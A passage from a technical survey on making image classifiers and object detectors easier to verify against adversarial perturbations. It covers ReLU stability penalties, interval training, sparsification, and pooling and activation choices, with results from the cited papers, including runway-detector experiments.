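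Deeper networks are also harder to train this way because the intervals grow with each layer. De Palma and colleagues applied interval losses to an 18-layer residual network, a type whose layers add their output to their input, using the short training schedule common in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP-certified accuracy was almost zero with MTL-IBP and nearly 20% with Exp-IBP, which handles very large interval losses better. A longer schedule with a gradual ramp might have improved these results, but researchers seeking high certified accuracy have mostly stayed with seven layers for this reason. Mao and colleagues also found that widening networks improved certified accuracy but deepening them did not. Most road-scene detectors are built around networks much deeper than CNN7.

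The largest images in these experiments are 64×64 pixels. Besides TinyImageNet, De Palma used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to that size. On the reduced ImageNet, at an epsilon of 1/255, CC-Dist had a standard accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12%, while its adversarially trained teacher had a standard accuracy of about 40%. An image of 64×64 pixels can show a cropped road sign in reasonable detail, but in a street scene of that size a distant pedestrian would cover only a pixel or two.

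## Regularisers that stabilise ReLUs and tighten bounds

Interval losses train a network on bounds for its outputs, whereas regularisers keep an ordinary or adversarial loss and add a penalty on the network's weights or hidden neurons.

### The ReLU stability loss

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input over the perturbation set. For an unstable ReLU, the product u·l is negative. Simply counting unstable ReLUs would give gradient descent nothing to follow, because the count doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute,

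−tanh(1 + u·l),

summed over all ReLUs and multiplied by a small weight. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the penalty is close to −1 for a safely stable ReLU and close to 1 for a very unstable one.

The neuron h₁ in the worked network has l = −0.15 and u = 0.25, which gives a penalty of about −0.745. A neuron with l = −2 and u = 2 has a higher penalty, about 0.995, but its gradient is smaller because tanh is almost flat there. A small change in either of its bounds changes the penalty by only 0.02 times as much. For h₁ the factor is 0.11 for the lower bound and 0.07 for the upper one, and for a neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 it is exactly 1. The loss therefore has the most effect on moderately unstable neurons and little effect on those with the widest bounds.

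Training needs the bounds l and u at every step. Xiao and colleagues compute them with IBP or with a tighter version that cancels terms passing through ReLUs that are always on. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], two such neurons might compute x + 2 and 2 − x. The tighter version gives their sum as exactly 4, while IBP gives [3, 5]. In the third layer of one of their networks, IBP overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by 120% and the tighter version by 37%. The tighter version uses more memory, so they used IBP for larger networks. With either method, the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU and some stable ones.

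### The 2018 experiments

The main experiment used MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers and about 4,800 ReLUs. Epsilon was 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels. The verifier turned each unstable ReLU into a yes-or-no variable and passed the problem to a commercial solver. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

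| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

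The verifier had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and 120 seconds per image for the others.

The second and third rows make the weights sparse (mostly zero). Xiao and colleagues attribute the benefit to the solver having fewer variables. Their figures suggest that the penalty on absolute weights also helps by stabilising ReLUs. It removed two thirds of the unstable ones, presumably because smaller absolute weights give smaller interval radii. Deleting the remaining small weights hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs but still halved the solving time, so that gain must come from the smaller problem. For the fourth row, they replaced a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images switched it on, and with the identity function if fewer than 10% switched it off.

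The stability loss then made solving 13 times faster and lowered standard accuracy by 0.26 points. Only 0.05% of images remained undecided. Solving was about eight times faster at an epsilon of 0.2 and four times faster at 0.3. With a heavier penalty at an epsilon of 0.1, solving was 65 times faster than without the stability loss, and standard accuracy fell by one point.

These factors overstate the saving because they exclude the time spent setting up each problem, most of which goes on computing bounds. Setup took 9.6 seconds per image without the stability loss and 5.0 seconds with it. With setup included, the total fell from about 16 seconds per image to 5.5, a factor of three. Current verifiers compute bounds on graphics processors, so these timings are now mainly of historical interest. The reduction in unstable ReLUs is more likely to carry over to them.

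The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. At a radius of 2/255, the stability loss raised certified accuracy only from 45.53% to 45.93%, while standard accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%. At 8/255, certified accuracy nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that withstood a PGD attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network became easier to verify without becoming more robust. Solving was 1.6 times faster at 2/255 and 3.7 times faster at 8/255, or 1.3 and 2.6 times faster with set-up time included.

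### Penalising the looseness of the relaxation

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, penalise the gap between an unstable ReLU and its linear relaxation. The tightest such relaxation is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is

½ · (−l) · u.

The area is about 0.019 for h₁ and 2 for the neuron with bounds of −2 and 2. A stable ReLU has no triangle, so it incurs no penalty. Unlike the tanh loss, the area penalty has its largest gradients on the widest neurons. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the lower bound is u/2, which is eight times as large for the wide neuron as for h₁.

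Their method, IBP-R, computes the bounds with interval arithmetic and adds the areas to an adversarial loss. The attacks search a set at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified, so that the network is robust with some margin. An L1 penalty on the weights keeps the network sparse. One variant omits the area penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, since no proof is possible there.

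The networks had four or five layers and 2.1 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% standard accuracy and 61.97% certified accuracy. COLT, an earlier method that trains layer by layer and uses a similar area penalty, reached 78.37% and 61.88% but took more than three times as long to train. The best methods in the earlier table have certified accuracies about 2.5 points higher than IBP-R's, but they use larger networks. At 8/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy was 27.87%, well below the 35% that plain IBP achieves.

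De Palma and colleagues give no verification time for the same network without the area penalty, so the penalty's effect on speed is unknown. Verification was slow even with their best branching rule. It took an average of 113 seconds per image at 2/255, where 5.7% of images timed out after half an hour, and 237 seconds at 8/255, where 12.6% timed out.

### Narrow intervals and live neurons

A penalty can also make IBP training itself work better. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced IBP's long schedules to two causes. The first is the initial widening of the intervals: with a common choice of random weights, a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs makes them about 45 times wider. Their smaller initial weights keep the average width constant, and their penalty on growing intervals controls it while epsilon rises. If Δ₀ is the average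 interval width at the input and Δᵢ the average width in layer i, the penalty for that layer is

max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ) / τ,

averaged over the layers. With τ = 0.5, for example, it is zero until a layer's intervals are twice as wide as the input's, and reaches 0.5 when they are four times as wide.

The other cause is that interval training switches too many neurons off. A ReLU that is off over the whole perturbation set outputs zero, so its output interval has no width. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, but a neuron that is off for most images contributes almost nothing to classification. The second penalty uses two ratios, which compare how much the always-on and always-off neurons in a layer contribute to the mean and the variance of the interval centres. It applies when either ratio leaves the range from τ to 1/τ. Both penalties fade to zero as epsilon reaches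 its final value.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a seven-layer network, the two penalties together raised standard accuracy from 45.4% to 48.3% and certified accuracy from 32.4% to 34.4%. The initial weights, batch normalisation and 160-epoch schedule were the same with and without the penalties. Training took about 9% longer than with plain IBP on the same schedule, but earlier methods had needed 2,000 to 3,200 epochs for similar results. Shi and colleagues certified their networks with IBP alone, which was already fast, so the time saved is in training. They also trained residual networks and used TinyImageNet, making these the largest tests of any penalty described here.

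The ReLU stability loss appears to add little to interval training. Shi and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues (2021), report that it did not improve certified training. This is plausible because an interval loss already favours narrow intervals and stable neurons.

### Weights of one sign

Interval arithmetic can miss cancellations between layers. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) prove in *T4V* that it misses none if all the weights within each layer have the same sign, although the theorem covers only the linear parts of the network.

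Their method, training for verification, penalises the size of each layer's negative weights nine times as heavily as that of its positive weights. The trained networks had almost no negative weights of any size. If no weight is negative, making a pixel brighter can never lower any neuron's value, so the network cannot compute an edge detector such as x₁ − x₂. This restriction on signs is stricter than the one Mao and colleagues found for interval training.

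Lin and colleagues tested fully connected networks of up to 1,000 neurons on MNIST and a convolutional network of about 17,700 neurons on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 73.38% before the penalty. They report the results as curves and give no speed-up factor. The share of images that the verifier decided within the time limit rose to as much as 90% for the two-layer MNIST networks. This share is not certified accuracy, because it includes images for which the verifier found a counterexample. A light penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain penalty weight. Results for the larger networks varied widely between training runs.

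### Consistent neuron behaviour

The penalties on unstable ReLUs described so far all need bounds for every neuron. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, train without computing bounds. They search the perturbation set for an image x′ on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original image x, then train the network to reduce the difference. They measure similarity in each layer by the cosine similarity between the ReLU inputs for x and those for x′, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. This replaces a count of the neurons whose inputs change sign, which would be the ideal measure but has no useful gradient. Layers with fewer neurons get more weight, and a further term keeps the class probabilities for x and x′ similar.

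Cosine similarity is a rough substitute for counting the neurons that switch. If the ReLU inputs in a layer change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second neuron switches off, but the similarity is 0.9998. The search may also miss the image that switches the most neurons. Even so, the method stabilised many neurons in practice.

Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at an epsilon of 0.3 and verified 1,000 images with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds each. On a network with 1.9 million parameters and noise of 0.2, the verifier proved 46.3% of images robust after training with their method, compared with 1.5% after training with the stability loss and 2.3% after the better of two kinds of adversarial training. Standard accuracy was 99.0% with their method and 99.1% to 99.3% with the others. On a network with 0.17 million parameters, verification at noise of 0.2 took 8.7 seconds per image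 with their method and 39.1 seconds with the stability loss.

The comparison with the stability loss is probably unfair. On the smaller network at noise of 0.3, Liu and colleagues proved robustness for 3.9% of images after training with that loss, and 1.4% of the neurons were stable. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues had proved robustness for 80.68% at the same noise level, using a network of about the same size and a slower verifier. About 98% of that network's ReLUs were stable. Its standard accuracy was 97.33%, compared with 99.2% in the newer experiment, so Liu and colleagues may have given the loss too little weight or left out the sparsity measures. The consistency method alone reached 47.4%, also well below the 2018 result.

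Combining the two penalties worked much better than either alone in this experiment. The smaller network reached a proved rate of 79.0% at noise of 0.3, with a standard accuracy of 96.4%. The larger one reached 88.5% at noise of 0.2, with a standard accuracy of 98.8%. One penalty uses bounds that cover the whole perturbation set and the other uses an actual image from it, so they may correct different neurons.

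On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Liu and colleagues tuned each method to a similar standard accuracy before comparing them. Their method led to the most verified images in every accuracy range, on networks of up to 2.4 million parameters. In the largest network, up to 80.1% of neurons were stable at a standard accuracy of at least 77%. They report most of these results only in charts, for 200 test images.

### Making a finished network sparse

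Retraining is not always possible. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, replace a trained network's weights one layer at a time. For each layer, they solve a linear programme that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases. On every image in a validation set, each ReLU in that layer and the later ones must stay on or off as before, the layer's outputs must stay within a set tolerance, and the predicted class must not change.

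Baninajjar and colleagues tested fully connected MNIST networks with 100 to 3,000 hidden neurons. Changing the weights took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons each, a linear relaxation verifier called ERAN proved 22.5% of test images robust to noise of 0.01 before the weight changes and 80% after. With SafeDeep, a more precise verifier, the share rose from 73% to 90%, and the time per image fell from 240 seconds to 94. They also report up to 76 times as many proofs, but that figure compares 76 images with one.

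On the smallest network, a complete verifier checked 1,800 combinations of an image and a wrong class. It proved robustness for 41 of them on the original network and 1,237 on the sparse one, and timeouts fell from 954 to 288. In 269 of the newly proved cases, the verifier had found a counterexample for the original network, so part of the gain is real robustness. Networks pruned by deleting the smallest weights, without the linear programme, were no easier to verify than the unpruned one. Xiao and colleagues did benefit from deleting small weights, but only after training had pushed most weights towards zero.

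Accuracy on MNIST stayed about the same at zero tolerance, but a tolerance of 30% lowered it from above 90% to 80% on the eight-layer network. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested small convolutional networks for medical signals, where average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for detecting epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for irregular heartbeats. The method guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only for the validation images, of which there were 200 for MNIST. Each first-layer neuron has 785 adjustable values, and at zero tolerance at most 200 of them need to be non-zero to meet 200 conditions. The new network may therefore behave quite differently on other images, so anyone using this method needs to test it again.

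### Whether stability costs expressive power

The main objection to stabilising ReLUs is that a stable ReLU adds no nonlinearity over the perturbation set, where it is either zero or the identity. If every ReLU is stable, the whole network is linear over that set, and a linear network cannot tell apart most things that matter in a photograph.

This restriction is only local, however. A ReLU may be on for one image and off for another, so the network can still be highly nonlinear across different images. Within one perturbation set the correct class doesn't change, so a linear function may be all the network needs there. The difficulty is finding room for the switching points between the sets. Under noise of up to epsilon, a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is stable on an image x only if

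|w·x + b| ≥ epsilon · (sum of the absolute weights).

For the edge detector x₁ − x₂ to be stable, the contrast between the two pixels must differ from the switching point by at least 2 epsilon. In the worked network, keeping h₁ always off would require a bias of −0.25, and it would then miss every contrast below 0.25. Keeping it always on would require a bias of 0.15, and it would then no longer separate edges from flat areas.

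In the 2018 experiments, the stability loss lowered standard accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on MNIST, even with noise of up to 0.3, but by 3.5 and 10.2 points on CIFAR-10 with far less noise. Differences in contrast probably explain much of this gap. Most pixels in handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, so most contrasts are close to 0 or 1, and a ReLU's switching point can be far from both. Photographs have contrasts of every size, so some always lie close to the switching point. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

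Much of the drop in standard accuracy at 8/255 seems avoidable. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version that used plain intervals in the stability loss. It had 278 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with 666 without the loss and 54 with the tighter bounds. Going from 666 to 278 lowered standard accuracy by 4.5 points and raised certified accuracy by 11.8. Going from 278 to 54 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.7 points and raised certified accuracy by only 1.4. The two versions also differed in batch size, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that removing the last few hundred unstable ReLUs sacrifices standard accuracy for little gain in certified accuracy. At 2/255, the plain-interval version had the fewest unstable ReLUs, but its certified accuracy of 44.44% was lower than without any stability loss.

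Shi and colleagues' results suggest that how a ReLU becomes stable also matters. An always-off neuron passes no information to the next layer, unlike an always-on one. Balancing the two kinds raised both accuracies, so some of the drop in accuracy attributed to linearity may come from dead neurons. The stability loss does not distinguish between them, because u·l is positive in either case.

A verifier can also use stability that training did not create. When branch and bound fixes one ReLU as on or off, other ReLUs may become stable within that case. Duong and colleagues built a verifier that detects these neurons, which leaves it fewer cases to split. It works on the original network without retraining, which matters because a proof about a retrained network does not apply to the original. With such a verifier, it makes sense to stop training when a few hundred ReLUs are still unstable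 instead of trying to stabilise them all.

### What would change for a detector

All of these experiments use classifiers of digits, clothing, small photographs or medical signals, rather than object detectors or segmentation networks. The closest case is the cut-down YOLOv2 from the 2026 competition, which was trained with a penalty on large weights.

Most of the penalties would need no change, since they depend only on the network's weights or the bounds of its hidden neurons, not on its outputs. The consistency method would need a new output term for box coordinates. The linear programme of Baninajjar and colleagues looks impractical at this scale, because with 200 validation images the runway detector's 918,000 ReLUs would give more than 180 million on-or-off conditions.

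Scale is the main problem for the other methods too. About 2% of the ReLUs in Xiao and colleagues' best MNIST network were still unstable. At the same rate, the runway detector would have around 19,000 unstable ReLUs per image, far more than any network they verified. A stability penalty would therefore have to be combined with a smaller network or a lower input resolution.

A first-layer edge detector is stable under uniform brightness changes whatever the contrast, so penalising instability under these changes does not push the network to suppress faint edges. For a road vehicle that must detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk, this penalty is probably much less harmful than one on instability under noise.

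## Choosing layers that are easy to bound

Besides changing a network's weights through certified training or regularisers, a designer can replace a layer with one that a verifier can bound more tightly. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) replaced one kind of layer in a runway detector and cut the average verification time in one test from 27 minutes to under one minute.

### How common layers affect the bounds

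In the table, "exact" under intervals means each output's interval is as narrow as the input intervals allow. Under linear relaxation, it means the layer needs no enclosure. The last column lists the cases a verifier may have to split a layer into before its bounds become exact.

| Layer | Intervals (IBP) | Linear relaxation | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, with or without a stride | Exact; widths grow with the absolute weights | Exact | None |
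| Transposed convolution | Same as convolution, but with more outputs than inputs | Exact | None |
| Average pooling | Exact; never wider than the widest input | Exact | None |
| Bilinear upsampling | Exact; never wider than the widest input | Exact | None |
| Max pooling | Exact; never wider than the widest input | Approximate, unless one input is always the largest | Up to four cases per 2×2 window |
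| Skip connection (addition) | Adds the widths of both branches, even where they cancel | Exact | None |
| Batch normalisation, once trained | Exact; multiplies widths by a fixed factor | Exact | None |
| Layer normalisation | Loose | Approximate | Splitting helps but never makes it exact |
| ReLU | Exact | Approximate if unstable | Two cases |
| LeakyReLU | Exact | Approximate if unstable | Two cases |
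| SiLU | Exact if the program allows for the curve's minimum | Approximate | Splitting helps but never makes it exact |
| Sigmoid and exponential box decoding | Exact for each number | Approximate | Splitting helps but never makes it exact |
| Softmax attention | Loose | Approximate | Splitting helps but never makes it exact |

Even with exact intervals at every layer, IBP's result for the whole network can be loose, as it was for the worked network.

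Linear relaxation needs no approximation for layers that only add and multiply by fixed numbers. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) represents a set of images as one central image plus variable amounts of several others. Convolution, average pooling and trained batch normalisation turn such a set into another of the same form, also without approximation. When Tran and colleagues analysed VGG19, a large image classifier, its 5 max-pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers took most of the computing time.

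A strided convolution, which skips positions as it moves across the image, also reduces the number of ReLUs. On a 64×64 map with 16 channels, an ordinary convolution feeds 65,536 ReLUs, while one with a stride of two feeds 16,384. Average pooling after the ordinary convolution's ReLUs doesn't remove any of them.

Segmentation networks and many detectors enlarge their feature maps in later layers. Bilinear upsampling fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. A transposed convolution learns its weights, which can be a mix of positive and negative, so it may widen intervals. Doubling the height and width by either method quadruples the number of ReLUs in the next layer, so verification is easier if the enlargement comes at the very end. If bilinear upsampling is the last step and the same class has the highest score at all four neighbouring positions, that class also has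 the highest score at every pixel between them, so the verifier needs to check only the smaller map.

Skip connections carry values past one or more layers, usually by adding them to those layers' output. If the layers compute −0.5x from an input x, the sum is 0.5x. IBP adds the widths of the intervals for x and −0.5x, which gives an interval three times too wide, while linear relaxation keeps the cancellation between the two terms.

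Smooth curves are harder to branch on than a ReLU. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, which need no approximation, while splitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, leaves two curves that still do. SiLU, which many recent YOLO detectors use, multiplies x by the sigmoid of x and has a minimum of about −0.28. For x in [−2, 0] its range is about [−0.28, 0], but a program that multiplies the interval for x by the interval for its sigmoid gets the wider interval [−1, 0].

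YOLOv2 computes a box's centre by applying a sigmoid to one raw output and its width by applying an exponential to another. Both functions are increasing, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the exact range. Converting the centre and width to corner coordinates loosens the bounds. If the centre lies in [48, 52] and the width in [18, 22], the left edge lies in [37, 43] and the right edge in [57, 63]. These edge ranges alone would allow any width from 14 to 26. Brückner and colleagues avoid this by keeping the limits on centre and width when they bound the IoU. Keeping these limits also matters for losses that include boxes.

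Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both of which change with the input. Suppose a layer has just two values, one in [0.9, 1.1] and the other in [−1.1, −0.9]. The first normalised value is always 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Step-by-step interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5, because it treats the value, the mean and the standard deviation as independent.

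Attention has a similar problem. It computes a weighted average of values from different parts of the image. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. If two scores each lie in [−0.5, 0.5], each weight lies in [0.27, 0.73]. When both values are 10, the average must be 10, but IBP gives about [5.4, 14.6] because it treats the weights as independent, even though they must sum to 1. In a real network the values also vary, which loosens the bounds further. Brückner and colleagues list attention among the parts of newer YOLO models that remain very hard to verify, along with anchor-free heads, which predict boxes without starting from preset shapes.

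### Why max pooling suits one verifier and not another

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, usually 2×2. A simpler example is a window containing only the two pixels from the worked network, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.35, 0.55]. The maximum is monotone, meaning it never falls when an input rises, so IBP takes the larger of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper limits. The result, [0.4, 0.6], is the true range.

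Linear relaxation has to enclose the maximum between two linear functions. Since

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

the maximum contains the same unstable ReLU as the worked network. Substituting the upper line from that example gives

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.625x₁ + 0.375x₂ + 0.09375,

which can be as large as 0.675. IBP's upper limit of 0.6 is tighter.

The advantage reverses if the next layer subtracts x₁. The true range of max(x₁, x₂) − x₁ is [0, 0.15]. IBP subtracts one interval from the other and gets [−0.2, 0.2], while the linear bounds, with x₁ as the lower line, give exactly [0, 0.15].

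If average pooling replaces max pooling, the linear bounds are exact at both steps. The IBP bounds don't get tighter, because the interval after the subtraction is still 0.4 wide. Max pooling is therefore not a problem for a network that engineers train and certify with intervals alone. But the best certified accuracies depend on branch and bound with linear relaxations.

Max pooling also adds cases to split. According to Tran and colleagues, the worst-case number of cases is the number of values in a window raised to the power of the number of outputs. Pooling one 64×64 channel down to 32×32 can produce 4^1024 cases, the same number that 2,048 unstable ReLUs can produce. Their approximate method avoids splitting by adding one new variable for each window whose maximum is undecided.

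### Average and max pooling on a runway detector

Brückner and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector with 8.7 million parameters, on runway images of 64×64 pixels. One used average pooling and the other max pooling. The mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 40.90% with average pooling and 41.67% with max pooling. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 86.59% and 86.88%, respectively.

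They then tried to verify each version on 50 images that it detected correctly, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The verifier had to prove that the highest-scoring box would keep the right class, a sufficient score and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The table shows how many images were proved robust, how many timed out and how many had a counterexample, followed by the average time over all 50 images.

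| Change to the image | Average pooling | Mean time | Max pooling | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.01 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 3 s | 50 / 0 / 0 | 113 s |
| Brightness, 0.05 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 10 s | 48 / 2 / 0 | 556 s |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 20 s | 41 / 9 / 0 | 970 s |
| Brightness, 0.3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 56 s | 15 / 33 / 2 | 1,602 s |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 47 / 0 / 3 | 90 s | 0 / 45 / 5 | 1,620 s |
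| Brightness, 0.8 | 36 / 0 / 14 | 106 s | 0 / 34 / 16 | 1,226 s |
| Brightness, 1.0 | 28 / 0 / 22 | 104 s | 0 / 27 / 23 | 975 s |
| Contrast, 0.1 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 16 s | 30 / 20 / 0 | 1,229 s |
| Contrast, 0.3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 39 s | 6 / 44 / 0 | 1,751 s |
| Contrast, 0.5 | 49 / 0 / 1 | 59 s | 0 / 49 / 1 | 1,764 s |
| Contrast, 1.0 | 0 / 0 / 50 | 44 s | 0 / 5 / 45 | 183 s |
| Motion blur at 0°, 0.3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 17 s | 50 / 0 / 0 | 347 s |
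| Motion blur at 0°, 1.0 | 45 / 0 / 5 | 91 s | 29 / 20 / 1 | 1,454 s |
| Motion blur at 45°, 1.0 | 47 / 0 / 3 | 101 s | 21 / 19 / 10 | 1,242 s |

With average pooling, the verifier decided every image in every test, including the tests at two further blur angles. At a brightness change of 0.3, it ran about 28 times faster than with max pooling. The true speedup must be larger, because 33 of the runs with max pooling stopped at the time limit.

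The comparison measures how easy the networks are to verify more than how robust they are. Under brightness changes, the verifier found nearly as many counterexamples with average pooling as with max pooling, so the two networks may be about equally robust, although the cases that timed out could change this. Under strong blur at 45°, however, it found 10 counterexamples with max pooling and 3 with average pooling.

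The version with average pooling was also trained for 400 epochs, and the one with max pooling for 800. Brückner and colleagues tuned the number of epochs, so each mAP is probably close to the best they could get from that design. The extra training might still explain part of the 0.77-point difference in mAP, and a difference that small could also be chance, since they report only one model of each kind. Longer training may have affected the bounds too, but it probably doesn't explain a 28-fold difference in time.

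All these tests vary a single quantity, such as brightness, and none uses white noise, which would leave far more ReLUs and pooling windows undecided. But brightness changes are relevant to driving, and the results go well beyond earlier attempts on large detectors. Brückner and colleagues also used average pooling to verify an SSD, another well-known type of detector, with 11 million parameters and 128×128-pixel images. At a brightness change of 0.1, the verifier proved the detector robust on 40 of 50 images and found counterexamples for the other 10, averaging 731 seconds per image. The researchers say average pooling affected this detector's precision only mildly, but they give accuracy figures for both kinds of pooling only for YOLOv3-tiny.

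### The tightest bounds for LeakyReLU

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. If the input can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive, the upper bound is the straight line joining the function's two end points. The lower bound can be any line through zero with a slope s between α and 1. The area between this line and the function is

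½ · l² · (s − α) + ½ · u² · (1 − s).

This expression changes at a constant rate as s changes, so its smallest value must be at one end of the allowed range. Brückner and colleagues therefore use this rule for the lower bound:

αx if u < |l|, and x otherwise.

Earlier work always used αx as the lower bound. For α = 0.1 and an input in [−2, 5], the area between the upper and lower bounds is then 15.75. The new rule uses x instead, because the input range extends further above zero than below it, and this reduces the area to 6.3.

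With α = 0, the rule becomes the one CROWN normally uses for a ReLU. For the same input interval, LeakyReLU's area is 1 − α times the ReLU's, which would be 7 in this example. The smaller area makes LeakyReLU slightly easier to bound, but a verifier has to split it just as often.

The rule minimises the area for one neuron, which doesn't always give the tightest bound on the network's output. Brückner and colleagues therefore also let the verifier adjust the slope by gradient descent. They report no verification times for the older rule, so the rule's effect on speed is unknown. The rule would cause the same kind of jumps in a training loss as CROWN's rule does.

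LeakyReLU may have a different advantage in interval training, which tends to switch too many ReLUs off. Where a ReLU would be off, a LeakyReLU still passes on a signal, with an interval α times as wide as its input interval. It should therefore leave fewer neurons dead, but with somewhat wider intervals. None of the experiments described here tests this.

### Normalisation during certified training

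Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the layer is affine and an engineer can merge it into the preceding convolution without changing the network's output.

During training, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of images, so one image's bounds depend on the others in the batch. Shi and colleagues compute μ and σ from the unaltered images and use the same values for the interval bounds. They put batch normalisation after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last, whereas earlier certified training left it out of some or all layers. Before the learned scale γ and shift β are applied, normalisation moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer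 ReLUs are always off.

There are two possible drawbacks. First, dividing by σ widens intervals when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 1, for example, every interval doubles in width. This can partly undo the effect of the small initial weights that Shi and colleagues use to keep intervals narrow, although those weights still helped in their tests. Second, intervals centred on zero are the most likely to make a ReLU unstable, so a layer that helps interval training might leave more work for branch and bound.

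In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) identified two mistakes in earlier implementations of batch normalisation. One affects gradient accumulation, in which a program splits a batch into smaller parts to save memory and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. The earlier code computed μ and σ separately for each part, so the statistics were as noisy as those of a small batch. Their library computes them once for the full batch.

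The other mistake was to use running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss in the same training step. The two losses therefore came from slightly different networks, so researchers could not mix them properly. This may be one reason later work dropped the κ mix that Kaulen and colleagues found useful. Mao and colleagues use the current batch's statistics throughout.

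Teams training detectors are especially likely to run into the gradient accumulation problem, because only a few large images fit in memory at once. They could avoid it by fixing μ and σ at values from an earlier training run, but those values might fit the new weights poorly.

### Better verifiers for max pooling

Engineers can also keep max pooling and look for a verifier that handles it better. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns each pooling window into a chain of ReLUs by repeatedly applying the formula for max(x₁, x₂), then uses an existing convex relaxation for ReLU networks. To reduce computation, it bounds each difference in the chain with simple intervals instead of solving a separate problem for it. The maximum is monotone in each input, so the paper is wrong to describe max pooling as non-monotonic and outside the theory of IBP. CAPM itself uses the usual interval rule.

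Bai and colleagues tested CAPM on 100 images per network. On a small CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.0024, it proved 87.5% of the correctly classified images robust, compared with 26% for PRIMA, the best of three older verifiers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise is less than a third of the 2/255 common in certified training. On a larger network with 2.5 million parameters, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images, and CAPM was about 40 times faster.

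CAPM was not always more precise. On the largest MNIST network, with noise of 0.01, it proved 73% of images robust, while PRIMA and DeepPoly, another linear relaxation method, each proved 86%. CAPM was faster, taking 338 seconds per image, compared with 1,493 for DeepPoly and 5,560 for PRIMA.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative. Bai and colleagues report 95% for CAPM and 37% for α,β-CROWN on one small MNIST network. But they counted every image that needed branch and bound as a failure for α,β-CROWN, because such images took more than five minutes or more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory. Other experiments allow α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image, so it might have verified many of these images with more time.

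Others have found tighter linear bounds for the pooling window itself. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports certified robustness bounds up to 253.54% larger on networks with max pooling, and up to 63.70% larger on networks with sigmoid and similar activation functions. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) introduces MaxLin, which computes its bounds directly from the two largest upper limits and the two largest lower limits in each window. Compared with other tools, its reported certified robustness bounds are up to 110.60% larger, with speedups of up to 5.13 times. All these figures are best cases, and typical gains may be much smaller.

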